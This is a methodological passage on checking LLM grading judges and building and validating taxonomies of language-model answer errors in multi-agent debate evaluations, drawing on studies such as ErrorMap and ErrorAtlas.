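Such uneven treatment is common enough that evaluators should check for it. In the 2024 study, people gave the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama-2 almost the same score, 56.0% and 56.5%, while Llama-3 70B as judge gave them 57.0% and 64.0%. The 7.5-point error on the larger model also exceeds the 5-point maximum that Thakur and colleagues report for their best judges. In the mathematics part of the Japanese assessment, people scored GPT-5 at 85% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%, while GPT-4o as judge gave them 60% and 80%. Each of those figures comes from only ten answers, but a reversal that large would change the conclusion of most studies.

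A simple random sample of a debate's answers can include too few from a particular agent or round to reveal a problem. A stratified sample avoids this by taking a set number from each group. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) checked a GPT-4o judge this way in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They had people annotate 470 outputs spread across models, versions of each model, question sets and the judge's verdicts.

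For a debate, evaluators should group answers by agent, round and subject. Three agents answering in each of three rounds, on questions from four subjects, produce 36 groups. Sampling ten answers from each group gives 360. Ten answers are too few to assess a single group, but combining groups gives 120 answers per agent, 120 per round and 90 per subject. If 72% of an agent's answers are correct, an estimated sensitivity of 0.85 would have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points. A sample of that size would reveal serious bias against one agent, but not a difference of two or three points.

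An agent that is right 90% of the time gives only about 12 wrong answers in 120, too few to estimate specificity. Evaluators can collect more wrong answers by sampling the judge's rejections more heavily, as long as they weight the results afterwards. If Chae and colleagues had drawn 100 accepted and 100 rejected responses, human raters would have marked about 99 of the accepted responses and about 28 of the rejected ones correct. Dividing 99 by 127 gives a sensitivity of 0.78, which is too low because rejected responses make up half of the sample but only 37.9% of all responses. Weighting the accepted half by 0.621 and the rejected half by 0.379 gives the true sensitivity of 0.85.

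Spreading the sample over many questions is usually better than marking every answer to a few, since one bad reference answer can spoil all the verdicts on a question. But if the study is about how answers change, people should also mark some agents' full sequences of answers.

The raters should follow the same written rules as the judge, without seeing its verdict, the agent's name or the round. At least two people should mark part of the sample independently, and evaluators should calculate agreement between these raters before they discuss their differences. Thakur and colleagues let raters mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for later review, which separates doubtful cases from careless ratings. Han and colleagues ran a trial of 350 tasks and required annotators to reach 80% accuracy before continuing.

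For part of the sample, raters should look up the answer themselves before they see the reference, so that they don't repeat its mistakes.

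## Building a fixed list of error types

Once people have checked the grading judge, evaluators can sort the answers it rejected by type of error. The count for each type depends heavily on the list they use, and no list is standard. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) points out that published types overlap, as when a list separates "lack of knowledge" from "incorrect reasoning". A model that lacks a fact will often reason its way to a wrong answer, so one mistake can fit both.

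Evaluators should first set aside failures that contain no answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) did this with 5,823 failed attempts by 18 models, of which 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% hit the output limit, and 0.1% were software faults.

### Starting from theory or from wrong answers

Researchers who work top-down choose the error types before they read any answers. *BizCompass* (2026) takes types such as sign errors, unit errors and common misconceptions from education research, and uses them to design wrong options for multiple-choice questions. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reuses three types from an earlier physics study: misinterpreting the picture, misapplying the physics, and choosing an option that doesn't match one's own reasoning. A borrowed list makes results easier to compare between studies, but it may lack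 types for errors that its makers never saw.

Building a list bottom-up means reading wrong answers, describing each mistake freely and then grouping the descriptions. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts did this with answers about research papers. In a second phase, with the draft list in front of them, they noticed several kinds of invented content they had missed the first time, which the researchers added. A bottom-up list fits the answers it came from but may fit others badly.

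Many studies combine the two approaches. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) began with two broad categories, model limitations and ambiguous questions, and looked for patterns within them. Three models answered 993 questions about Scrum, a framework for organising software teams. Two researchers then discussed selected errors from questions that all the models got wrong or only one got right. They found overgeneralisation, missed restrictive wording, and confusion between common practice and the official rules. Because they selected the errors this way, their findings give real examples of each type but don't show how common it is.

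*Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (2025) shows how to scale this up. Researchers read failed debates on coding tasks until they agreed on a set of categories, then gave a language model the definitions and four labelled examples and had it label the rest. The categories describe how the agents interacted, but the same procedure would work for individual answers. Evaluators should build the list on one sample of answers, then use it without changes to label a different sample. If the definitions change during labelling, a shift in error types between rounds may come from the new definitions instead of the debate.

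### Seven common types

Research on language models' errors commonly uses the types below. The set does not come from a single source, and no debate study seems to have applied the first three types together to individual answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is the closest match. Its list includes misinterpreted questions, missed exceptions, and calculation and format errors, but it labels whole debates rather than individual answers.

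| Type | What went wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | The model lacks a fact it needed | Ask for the fact by itself, several times. The model keeps getting it wrong. |
| Misreading | The model answers a different question from the one asked | Reword the question more plainly. The error disappears. |
| Overgeneralisation | The model applies a rule to a case it doesn't cover | Name the rule. It holds in the usual cases, and this case is an exception. |
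| Faulty inference | The model draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | Accept every fact the model states. The conclusion still doesn't follow. |
| Calculation | The model uses the right method but gets the wrong result | Redo the arithmetic and change nothing else. The answer becomes correct. |
| Omission | The model leaves out a required part that it knows | Ask for the missing part by itself. The model supplies it. |
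| Format | The model gives the right content in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer in the required form. It becomes correct. |

Testing for knowledge gaps, misreadings and omissions requires asking the agent new questions. The other four error types can be tested using only the written answer and its reasoning.

Asking for the fact by itself matters because a false statement is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the fact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two small Qwen3 models. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model rewrote the fact as a standalone question and asked the small model. In nearly 70% of the cases with a faulty step, the small model answered the standalone question correctly, so it had the fact but misstated it while reasoning.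 The share may differ for larger models or other questions, and some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

The same distraction can cause the same error every time a question is repeated, so *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) doesn't count a stable error as evidence of wrong knowledge. For quiz questions that came with a retrieved passage, it also tests the model without the passage. If the model then strongly favours the correct answer, the study attributes the error to the passage. In a debate, the other agents' messages could distract a model in the same way, so evaluators should ask the question on its own in a fresh conversation.

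### Types that overlap

Agent B may have answered "mammals never lay eggs" because it didn't know about the platypus, which would make its overgeneralisation a knowledge gap as well. Overgeneralisation is also a kind of faulty inference. A list needs a rule for errors that fit more than one type, for example that overgeneralisation takes priority whenever the answer depends on a generalisation that is usually true.

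Misreading overlaps with format errors when an agent misunderstands what kind of answer to give. *AgentGym2* (2026) puts both in one type, "Instruction Misinterpretation", which also covers ignoring instructions. This type fits debates poorly because an agent that misunderstood the question might learn something from the others, while an agent with a correct but badly formatted answer has nothing to learn about the subject. The expert schema for scholarly questions instead separates misunderstanding a question from replacing it with another one. This distinction is usually too fine to apply to short answers. For example, Agent C may have listed mammals that eat eggs because it misunderstood the question or because it replaced the question with another one.

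Types with the same name can also have different definitions:

- In *ChemDeduce* (2026), where models identify unknown chemicals from simulated experiments, a "misread" error contradicts the experimental evidence. These made up 37.3% of wrong identifications on average.
- In *AgriEval* (2025), 8% of 200 errors by GPT-4o-mini were "understanding errors", which include cases where the model misinterpreted its own knowledge.
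- In *AutoSurvey* (2024), "overgeneralization" means that a claim goes further than the source it cites. It accounted for 51% of 100 unsupported claims.

None of these figures estimates how often agents in a debate misread questions or overgeneralise.

Some lists describe errors without naming their causes. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) sorts wrong answers by whether they add to official health guidance, leave part of it out or contradict it. A rater can decide this from the two texts without knowing why the model erred. *Humanity's First Exam* records how close each answer came to the correct one. In 40% of the failed model-question pairs, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Either kind of label could be a useful second label in a debate, for changes such as B's switch to "only the platypus".

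### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

The broadest attempt at a general list comes from Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. ErrorMap is a method for building a taxonomy from wrong answers, and ErrorAtlas is a taxonomy that the researchers built with it. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did the analysis in five steps:

1. **Analyse each failure.** The model receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant words.
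2. **Find the first major error.** The model looks for the earliest serious mistake that led to the wrong answer, because later steps often go wrong as a result of it.
3. **Write a free label.** It summarises the mistake and gives it a short title of its own choosing.
4. **Group the labels.** The model reads the titles in batches of up to 500, proposes categories and revises them with each new batch. A final review removes overlaps. The list can have at most 25 categories.
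5. **Assign the labels.** The model puts each title into one category, 50 titles at a time.

Steps 4 and 5 can be repeated within a category to create subcategories.

The correct answers from other models are most useful when the reference gives only a final result, since they show how to reach it. They often don't need to be generated separately, because some of the agents' initial answers in the debate will be correct.

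The label can depend heavily on the reference answer. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described the drug's uses and risks. The reference also listed 13 inactive ingredients, so the analysis produced the title "Omission of Required Ingredient List". But GPT-4o may have misread the question as asking what kind of drug Tasmar is, which would be a different type of error. Many people would also accept the answer as it is.

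ErrorAtlas has 17 categories, drawn from roughly 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 question sets. The sample covers about 10% of each model's failures on each set. The eight most common categories are below, each with the closest match among the seven types.

| ErrorAtlas category | Prevalence | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | Omission |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | Misreading or format |
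| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | Faulty inference |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | Knowledge gap or misreading |
| Computation error | 8.5% | Calculation |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | Format |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | 7.1% | Misreading |
| Factual error | 5.7% | Knowledge gap |

The other nine categories, which include counting errors, wrong tool calls and unjustified refusals, add up to 25%. About 1% of failures fitted no category or were too hard to analyse.

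These percentages probably average over the question sets instead of pooling all the failures. Three sets of exam and competition questions (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH) alone account for 947 logical reasoning errors, which is more than 9.1% of 7,000. On those three sets, logical reasoning errors made up 35% of failures, computation errors 22% and missing elements only 8%. The full collection also covers programming, tool use and medical notes, where it is easy to leave out a required field. Evaluators of a debate on factual questions can borrow the categories but shouldn't expect the same percentages.

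ErrorAtlas has no separate category for overgeneralisation. These errors fall under at least two categories, because "Misapplication of Rule" is a subcategory of logical reasoning errors and "Formula Misapplication Error" is a subcategory of computation errors. In one example, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. It used a formula for planes in general position, which these weren't, and answered 166 instead of 48. ErrorAtlas classes this clear overgeneralisation as a computation error. The fifth step makes such results more likely, because the model that assigns the categories receives only the short titles and not the answers.

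*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) groups issues more simply. A model names the most important issue in each poor output, then goes through the issues one by one, adding each to an existing type or starting a new one. The first issue always starts a type, so the final list could depend on the order of the issues. GPT-4o's description of the main issue matched the one written by people in 66% of 297 outputs.

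Similar lists of error types can still lead to different counts. On a task that involved rewriting toxic sentences, GPT-4o and a human annotator both came up with error types for sentences that were still toxic and for refusals. GPT-4o counted 12 sentences that were still toxic and 2 refusals, while the annotator counted 7 and 6.

### GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro

For comparison, in the older *MMLU-Pro* (2024), experts read 120 randomly chosen wrong answers by GPT-4o, which was then the best model on that question set, and judged the cause of each.

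| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39% |
| Missing knowledge | 35% |
| Calculation | 12% |
| Question understanding | 4% |
| Other | 10% |

The "Other" category consists of answers that selected no option (5%), problems in generating the text (2%), mistakes in the question set (2%) and failures to extract the answer (1%). In a sample of 120 answers, the gap between reasoning errors and missing knowledge is about five answers and could be due to chance. Errors in question understanding (4%) also amount to about five answers.

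The experts separated calculation from reasoning because a calculator or a short program can fix calculation errors. More generally, two error types are worth separating if evaluators would respond to them differently.

The 35% figure for missing knowledge is somewhat uncertain because experts judged it from the written answers, with no mention of asking GPT-4o for the missing facts separately. One example of missing knowledge, the misapplication of principles of optics, could also be overgeneralisation.

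Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on MMLU-Pro and got five categories: logical reasoning errors, mathematical mistakes, factual errors, incomplete answers and misinterpreted prompts. They report that the distribution of GPT-4o's errors was similar to the one experts found, except that two of ErrorMap's categories correspond to one of the experts' and ErrorMap's list has no "other". The instructions for building the list forbid vague categories such as "Other", so the lack of one doesn't show that every error fitted one of the five. Mistakes in the question set and failed extractions, which made up 3% of the experts' sample, have no obvious place among them.

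Under the broader ErrorAtlas list, factual errors were only 3% of failures on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH combined, a much smaller share than the experts attributed to missing knowledge. Part of the gap must come from the different models and the added mathematics questions. But another 12% of failures were labeled "incorrect identification", and the experts might have called some of these missing knowledge. Claims about how often models fail for lack of knowledge therefore mean little unless the error types are defined.

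### Choices that change the totals

Evaluators have to decide whether an answer can have more than one label. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 1,430 debates with problems in using tools or evidence received 1,709 labels of that kind. The choice affects how common each error appears. If 30 of 100 wrong answers contain only a knowledge gap, 30 only a calculation error and 40 both, then allowing several labels puts each type in 70% of the answers. If evaluators label only the first error in each answer, and the knowledge gap always comes first, knowledge gaps make up 70% of the labels and calculation errors 30%. Single labels are easier to total because they add up to 100%, but they hide errors that occur later in the reasoning.

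Giving each answer a single label also requires a rule for choosing among several errors. ErrorMap labels the first major error, while Chirkova and colleagues label the most important issue. A third option is to label a decisive error, one whose correction would make the answer right.

The gem problem shows how these rules can differ. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, or 595 gems. Suppose an agent miscalculates the rubies as 150, then doubles the number of diamonds instead of rubies and gets 350 emeralds, for a total of 675. The first error is a calculation error. The second is a misreading and matters more, since alone it would make the total 70 too high, compared with 30 for the calculation error. Neither is decisive, because correcting just one still leaves a wrong total. A judge can always choose an error using the first-error rule, which is probably the easiest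 to apply consistently, though it favours types that occur early.

Raters can also give each answer a single label by working through an ordered set of checks. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) checked whether GPT-4 had recalled the concepts needed for each of 100 science problems, turned them into the right equations and computed the result correctly. It counted 34 conceptual errors, 15 errors in the equations, 30 computation errors, one misunderstood question and 20 solutions with no error. If raters stop at the first failed check, the order of the checks partly determines the totals.

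Without an "other" type, raters have to force unusual errors into the nearest category. If "other" grows large, the list is probably missing a type. "Other" should be separate from "cannot tell", which is for answers that don't contain enough evidence to choose. Models may not choose "cannot tell" even when it is offered. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), language models labelled students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring dialogues. Their most common mistake for every true type was to choose "Conceptual Gap", even when the dialogue supported no diagnosis. Some types had only six examples, but models could overuse "knowledge gap" in the same way in debate studies.

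Including a type for faulty questions, reference answers and verdicts in the list keeps correct answers from being labelled as errors. In one of Chirkova and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4% on multiple-choice questions about dates. The model that analysed the failures put 29 of them under "Correct response judged as wrong". In one, the answer was "(A) 10/15/1924", but the string-matching program accepted only "(A)". After the researchers told Llama to end with just the letter and explained the date format, its score rose to 30%. Vilar and colleagues raised suspected faults in the answer key with the organisation that supplied the questions, which is safer than letting a model overrule the key.

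A labelling model, unlike a grading judge, needs the reasoning as well as the extracted answer, because an answer such as "only the platypus" doesn't reveal the cause of an error. ErrorMap left out tasks whose outputs contained no explanation for this reason. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives its judge the question, the reference answer, and the model's answer and reasoning. It handles correct and wrong answers in separate passes, since deciding whether a correct answer has sound reasoning is a different task from explaining a wrong one. For debates, the reasoning before an agent's initial answer is the best evidence, since later reasoning may only justify an answer adopted from another agent.

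### A labelling prompt

A prompt that follows these choices could read:

> You will see a question, its reference answer, an answer that a grader marked wrong, the reasoning written before that answer and, where available, correct answers by others. If the answer is correct, or the question or reference is faulty, reply "No model error" and explain. Otherwise, find the first mistake that affects the final answer and choose one label: knowledge gap (a needed fact is missing or false), misreading (the answer addresses a different question), overgeneralisation (a rule that is usually true is applied to an exception), faulty inference (the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated facts), calculation (the method is right but the result is wrong), omission (a required part is left out, and the text shows that the writer knew it) or format (the content is right but the form is wrong). If a mistake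 fits both overgeneralisation and another label, choose overgeneralisation. If the mistake is clear but fits no label, reply "Other" and describe it. If the text doesn't show which of two labels is right, reply "Cannot tell" and name both. Quote the mistake, and write one question that would test your label if put to the writer separately.

The table shows the prompt applied to the initial answers about egg-laying mammals, without any reasoning text. The fourth answer is the one a grading judge might wrongly reject.

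| Answer | Label | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Only the platypus | Cannot tell (knowledge gap or omission) | Do echidnas lay eggs? |
| Mammals never lay eggs | Overgeneralisation | Does the platypus lay eggs? |
| A list of mammals that eat eggs | Misreading | Which mammals reproduce by laying eggs? |
| The platypus and the spiny anteaters | No model error | None |

If A repeatedly replies that echidnas bear live young, the error keeps its provisional label of knowledge gap. If A replies that they lay eggs, the error was an omission.

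If B can correctly state that the platypus lays eggs, it had the exception available but applied the rule anyway. If it can't, a knowledge gap caused the overgeneralisation, so both labels fit and only the prompt's priority rule determines which one to use. If C answers the reworded question correctly, that would confirm that it misread the original. If it replies "only the platypus", it has a second problem that its first answer couldn't show.

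After the exchange, when B and C have both adopted A's answer, the prompt would return "cannot tell" for all three agents. The follow-up question about echidnas could still distinguish them, so evaluators need to ask it of each agent, not just A.

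## Testing whether error labels are reliable and name the real cause

A follow-up question can correct the label on one answer, but evaluators won't ask one for every wrong answer in a large study, so they need to know how far they can trust the labels. Two people may label the same answer differently, or a labelling model may choose an error type that people wouldn't. Even when all the raters agree, the type they choose may not be the real cause. For example, three raters could all label the answer "only the platypus" a knowledge gap when the agent knew about echidnas and left them out. Testing a cause takes an experiment on the model that made the error, because comparing raters only measures agreement.

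### How often raters agree

Two recent studies compared a model's error labels with people's. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that can run code and use other tools. GPT-5.6-sol then checked failed attempts for each of 17 error types, so one attempt could get several labels. Two people each did the same for 42 attempts, making 714 yes-or-no decisions per person.

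In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed models the same questions either as text or as a picture of the text, and gave each of 5,245 errors a single label. To check these, they compared labels that two people agreed on with labels from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Study | Raters | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two people | 86.8% | 0.472 |
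| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol and each person, averaged | 88.0% | 0.538 |
| Sun and colleagues | People and GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Sun and colleagues | People and Claude | 81.8% | 0.69 |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Claude | 79.5% | 0.64 |

The 88% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the 17 errors are absent from any given attempt and raters easily agree when an error is absent. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply that both people marked an error in about 57 of the 714 decisions, only one did in about 94, and neither did in about 563. Both people therefore marked the error in only 38% of the decisions where at least one did. A model that never marked any error would have agreed with the people on about 85% of decisions, less than three points below GPT-5.6-sol. Kappa is a fairer measure because it corrects for chance agreement.

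GPT-5.6-sol agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. It agreed with one person on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%, so checking it against only one person could have given either figure.

The comparison with people that produced the 88% figure also covered only the 17 main error types, so it didn't test the distinctions that matter most for factual questions. Knowledge errors, misreadings and calculation errors are optional subtypes of one broad type, "reasoning error", which GPT-5.6-sol found in 83.2% of wrong attempts.

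Sun and colleagues' list does separate these errors. All three raters gave the same label in 68.2% of cases. The researchers say they sampled 50 errors, but then every percentage would be a multiple of two. All four reported percentages fit a sample of 44. The two people gave one joint label, so there is no figure for how often people agree with each other when using this list.

The raters disagreed most about whether an error was one of fact or reasoning. They were instructed to call an error factual only if they could name the false belief and the correct fact, and to count misapplying correct knowledge as faulty reasoning. This distinction is hard to apply because a model that misapplies a principle often also states something false about it. For example, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention the false claim that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome. This could be a wrong fact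 or a confusion about what different molecules do.

Sun and colleagues also told raters that factual and reasoning errors cover about 90% of cases, and that they should rarely use the label for misinterpreted questions. Hints like these can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, because all raters receive the same ones. They can also hide cases where a model misread the question. Evaluators should define the error types without telling raters how common each one is.

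### Finding a mistake and naming its type

A labelling model has to find the mistake in an answer and then choose its type, and it can fail at either step. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) examined both steps. Six models marked problem passages in short reports written from data, such as weather forecasts, and in news articles containing propaganda. The models chose a type for each passage and gave a reason.

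The researchers reviewed 216 of these annotations without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% correct and another 9.2% partly correct. The models often found a real problem but chose the wrong type, for example by calling a contradiction "incoherent". Within each task, the sample included equal numbers of each type, so rare types count for more than they would in ordinary use. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

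People also chose the wrong error type. Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 annotations that paid workers had made on the data reports after passing a qualification test. They judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect, and couldn't decide on 7. The other 17 were wrong only in type. Ignoring type, 66 annotations were correct, and about a quarter of these had the wrong type.

Even the model annotations that the researchers judged correct matched the human annotations on only 51% of the marked text, and on only 24% when the error type also had to match. Disagreement with the human annotators was therefore weak evidence that a model was wrong.

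Evaluators of debate answers should measure separately whether raters point to the same mistake and whether they give it the same type. This is one reason to make a labelling model quote the mistake. If two raters quote different mistakes from one answer, the taxonomy needs a clearer rule about which mistake to label. If they quote the same mistake but give it different types, those types need clearer definitions or should be merged.

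Small changes to a prompt can also change which error a model identifies. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompts for ErrorMap's first stage, in which a model describes each error in its own words, and compared 100 pairs of the resulting descriptions by hand. In 45 pairs, one description covered part of the other, and in 30 the two differed only in how specific they were. The remaining 25 pairs described different errors. Evaluators can run the same check by labelling only a few hundred answers, once with each of two prompt wordings. Labels that change with the wording aren't reliable enough to show a difference between agents.

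Detailed definitions seem to help more consistently than examples. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt, Llama 3.3's match with human annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Adding five worked examples to the original prompt raised Llama's score to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's to 0.21.

### Confusion over overgeneralisation

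The closest evidence on overgeneralisation comes from research on fallacies in short arguments. In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 labelled arguments as sound or as one of 13 types of fallacy. One type, faulty generalisation, usually means drawing a broad conclusion from too few cases. It is related to, but different from, overgeneralisation, which means applying a rule to a case it doesn't cover.

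The researchers labelled 200 of the arguments themselves. When they chose false causality, which means wrongly treating one thing as the cause of another, GPT-4 often chose faulty generalisation instead. Their example of false causality is "I've never had the flu because I take my vitamins every day." A rater might hesitate over this example because the speaker also draws a conclusion from one person's experience.

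This kind of confusion can badly distort the measured share of the rarer error. For one version of Llama-2, GPT-4 labelled 27.5% of arguments as faulty generalisations and 2.5% as false causality. If a tenth of those faulty generalisations were really false causality, the true share of false causality would be about twice the labelled share. A rule that gives overgeneralisation priority over other labels, like the one in the labelling prompt suggested earlier, makes raters more consistent but could inflate the count of overgeneralisations in the same way. Also recording each rater's second-choice label would show how much of that count depends on the rule.

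Mouchel and colleagues also had paid workers check GPT-4's labels, with a much better result. The workers saw each label and chose "agree" or "disagree", and the majority agreed 95.5% of the time. But this is an easier test than labelling from scratch, because someone who would have chosen false causality may still accept faulty generalisation as a reasonable description.

The researchers report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 among the workers, using a measure that assumes a random rater would pick each option half the time. But the workers chose "agree" in nearly nine out of ten votes. If chance agreement is based on that rate instead, their figures give a value below 0.25. Evaluators could make such a check more informative by including some plausible wrong labels, to identify workers who accept labels without really checking them.

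Models may also leave some error types unused. GPT-4 never used four of the 13 fallacy types, and Kasner and colleagues found that models used a narrower range of types than people did. If a labelling model never uses "misreading", evaluators should test it on a few clear misreadings before they conclude that the agents made none.

### Errors in the question or reference answer

A model that labels errors may also count a faulty question as an agent's error. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied models that read both images and text. They collected questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one from the same family got wrong. Raters then decided whether the larger model had made a real error, had given the right answer in the wrong format, or had been marked wrong because of an ambiguous question or a bad reference answer.

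GPT-5.4 named the question or its annotation as the cause in 2.6% of 1,300 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 10.5%. The majority of three human raters did so in 15.7% of 127 cases. These figures suggest that people are more likely than the models to blame the question, but the size of the difference is unclear. The researchers deliberately gave the raters extra cases that one of the models had flagged, so 15.7% isn't an estimate for the full set.

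Agreement on the 127 shared cases is more informative. The human majority's label matched GPT-5.4's in 88.2% of them and Claude's in 84.3%. A rater who called every case a real model error, and never blamed the question, would also have scored 84.3%. By this measure, Claude did no better than that rater, and GPT-5.4 did only slightly better. The two models agreed on 90.8% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.30, compared with 0.65 among the three people on their smaller sample.

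The prompt may have contributed to the low figures. It told the models which answer was correct and which was not, and asked why the second model had failed. It also told them to blame the annotation only when there was strong evidence. This instruction prevents a labelling model from excusing every plausible answer, but it also has the model start by assuming that the reference is right.

Correct answers are recorded as failures often enough to matter. When Zhou and colleagues screened 60 attempts that their system had recorded as failures, they found that six were correct or equivalent answers, and they couldn't settle another nine. In Saxena and colleagues' study, the cases that people blamed on the annotation were concentrated in one question set with known problems and in questions that required a lot of knowledge, where the reference answer was often debatable. Factual questions in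 a debate carry the same risk. It's safer to check whether the answer is wrong before asking for the type of error, as a separate step, and to have people review any case that either of two unrelated models flags.

### ErrorMap's validation

The published validation scores for ErrorMap are high, but they measure less than they seem to.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the ErrorAtlas types covered 95.2% of 7,049 wrong answers. An answer counts as covered if a model could assign it any type on the list, even the wrong one, so a list with the single type "mistake" would cover every answer. The researchers also measured coverage on the answers they had used to build the list. New answers would better test whether the list is missing a type.

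To measure accuracy, the ErrorMap paper showed another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an error with two labels, the one ErrorMap had assigned and one picked at random from the rest of the list. The model chose the assigned label 92% of the time.

This test is easy to pass because a random alternative label usually describes a very different error from the real one. Suppose an agent makes a calculation error and the labeller calls it a reasoning error. If the random alternative is "inappropriate refusal" or "output formatting error", "reasoning error" will still look like the better choice.

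The effect is large enough to make the 92% almost uninformative. A labeller that always picked the second-best of the 17 types would never be right, but it would still score about 94% with a perfect checker. The random alternative would be the best type only one time in 16, and the checker would prefer the assigned label the other 15 times.

The test is stricter for a shorter list. ErrorMap's list for MMLU-Pro has five types and scored 91%, while a labeller that always chose the second-best type would score only 75%. But a score of 91% could still mean that 36% of the labels were wrong, if the checker were perfect and every wrong label were the second-best choice, because the alternative would reveal only a quarter of the errors (0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09).

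ErrorMap's labels may still be good, but the test can't distinguish good labels from near misses, which are the mistakes that matter when evaluators compare knowledge gaps with faulty inferences. A harder version would use the closest competing label as the alternative. Better still, a person could choose from the full list without seeing the assigned label.

In another check, the same Qwen model judged whether ErrorMap's full analyses of errors were correct, and it accepted 91.1% of them. Like the paid workers, it only had to accept or reject an existing explanation. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that checking an analysis is easier than writing one, though they acknowledge that this may not always be true.

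They also rebuilt the list of error types. With a larger sample and a reworded prompt, 88% of the original types reappeared. With a smaller sample and a smaller model, only 52% did, and the missing types included "factual error", the one closest to a knowledge gap. An evaluator who builds a list from a few hundred wrong answers could easily miss an important type or get a list that depends on which model wrote it.

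### Changing the question to test a cause

High agreement among raters can't show that an error label names the real cause, because they all read the same text and may draw the same wrong conclusion from it. A stronger test is to change only the supposed cause and run the model again. If the error disappears, that supports the label.

| Change | Label it tests | Result that supports the label | Comparison |
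|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the fact by itself | Knowledge gap | The model keeps getting it wrong | Questions about similar facts |
| Add the fact to the question | Knowledge gap | The answer becomes correct | Add a related fact that doesn't help |
| State the question more plainly | Misreading | The answer becomes correct | Reword it without making it clearer |
| Point out an exception to the rule | Overgeneralisation | The model stops applying the rule | Mention a case that fits the rule |

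Each test also needs a baseline in which the model answers the original question several more times. Evaluators choose these answers because they are wrong, so the model will get some right on a second attempt even if the question stays the same. If a model gets a question right half the time, a useless rewording will appear to fix half of its errors on that question.

Suppose agent C, which listed mammals that eat eggs, answers each version of the question 20 times. It gets the original right 4 times, a neutral rewording 5 times, and "Which mammals reproduce by laying eggs?" 17 times. This is good evidence that it misread the original question. If it had also answered the neutral rewording correctly 16 times, the agent would just be sensitive to small changes in wording.

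A change that fixes an answer can support more than one error label. Adding "echidnas lay eggs" to the original question could fix A's answer by supplying a missing fact, or C's by making clear that the question is about reproduction. Evaluators should try several changes on the same error and compare how much each one helps. Adding a fact is a weaker test than asking for it separately, because the added fact can give away the answer, as it nearly does here.

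Pointing out an exception has a similar weakness. If B is told that the platypus lays eggs, it may add this to its answer but keep its rule. A follow-up about echidnas would show whether it still applies the rule to other exceptions. B may also change its answer just to match what the question's writer suggests. Pointing out a false exception, such as an egg-laying hedgehog, would test for that.

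### A test with pictures of text

Sun and colleagues tested their explanation this way. Several models did much worse on school mathematics when the problem was given as a picture. They may have misread the text in the picture, or read it correctly but skipped the working. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about 122 words per answer when the problem was given as text and about 4 when it was given as a picture.

To separate the two causes, the researchers had each model copy out the text from the picture and then solve the problem from its own copy. In another test, they added "Please think step-by-step" to the picture. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

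| Model | Text | Picture | Copied out, then solved | Picture with step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 | 73.2 |

"Misread the picture" would have been the wrong label for most of Qwen's errors. Qwen solved almost all the problems when working from its own copy of them, so it could read the pictures. A short instruction to reason recovered most of the lost accuracy, and training Qwen on its own written solutions raised its accuracy on pictures to 92.7%.

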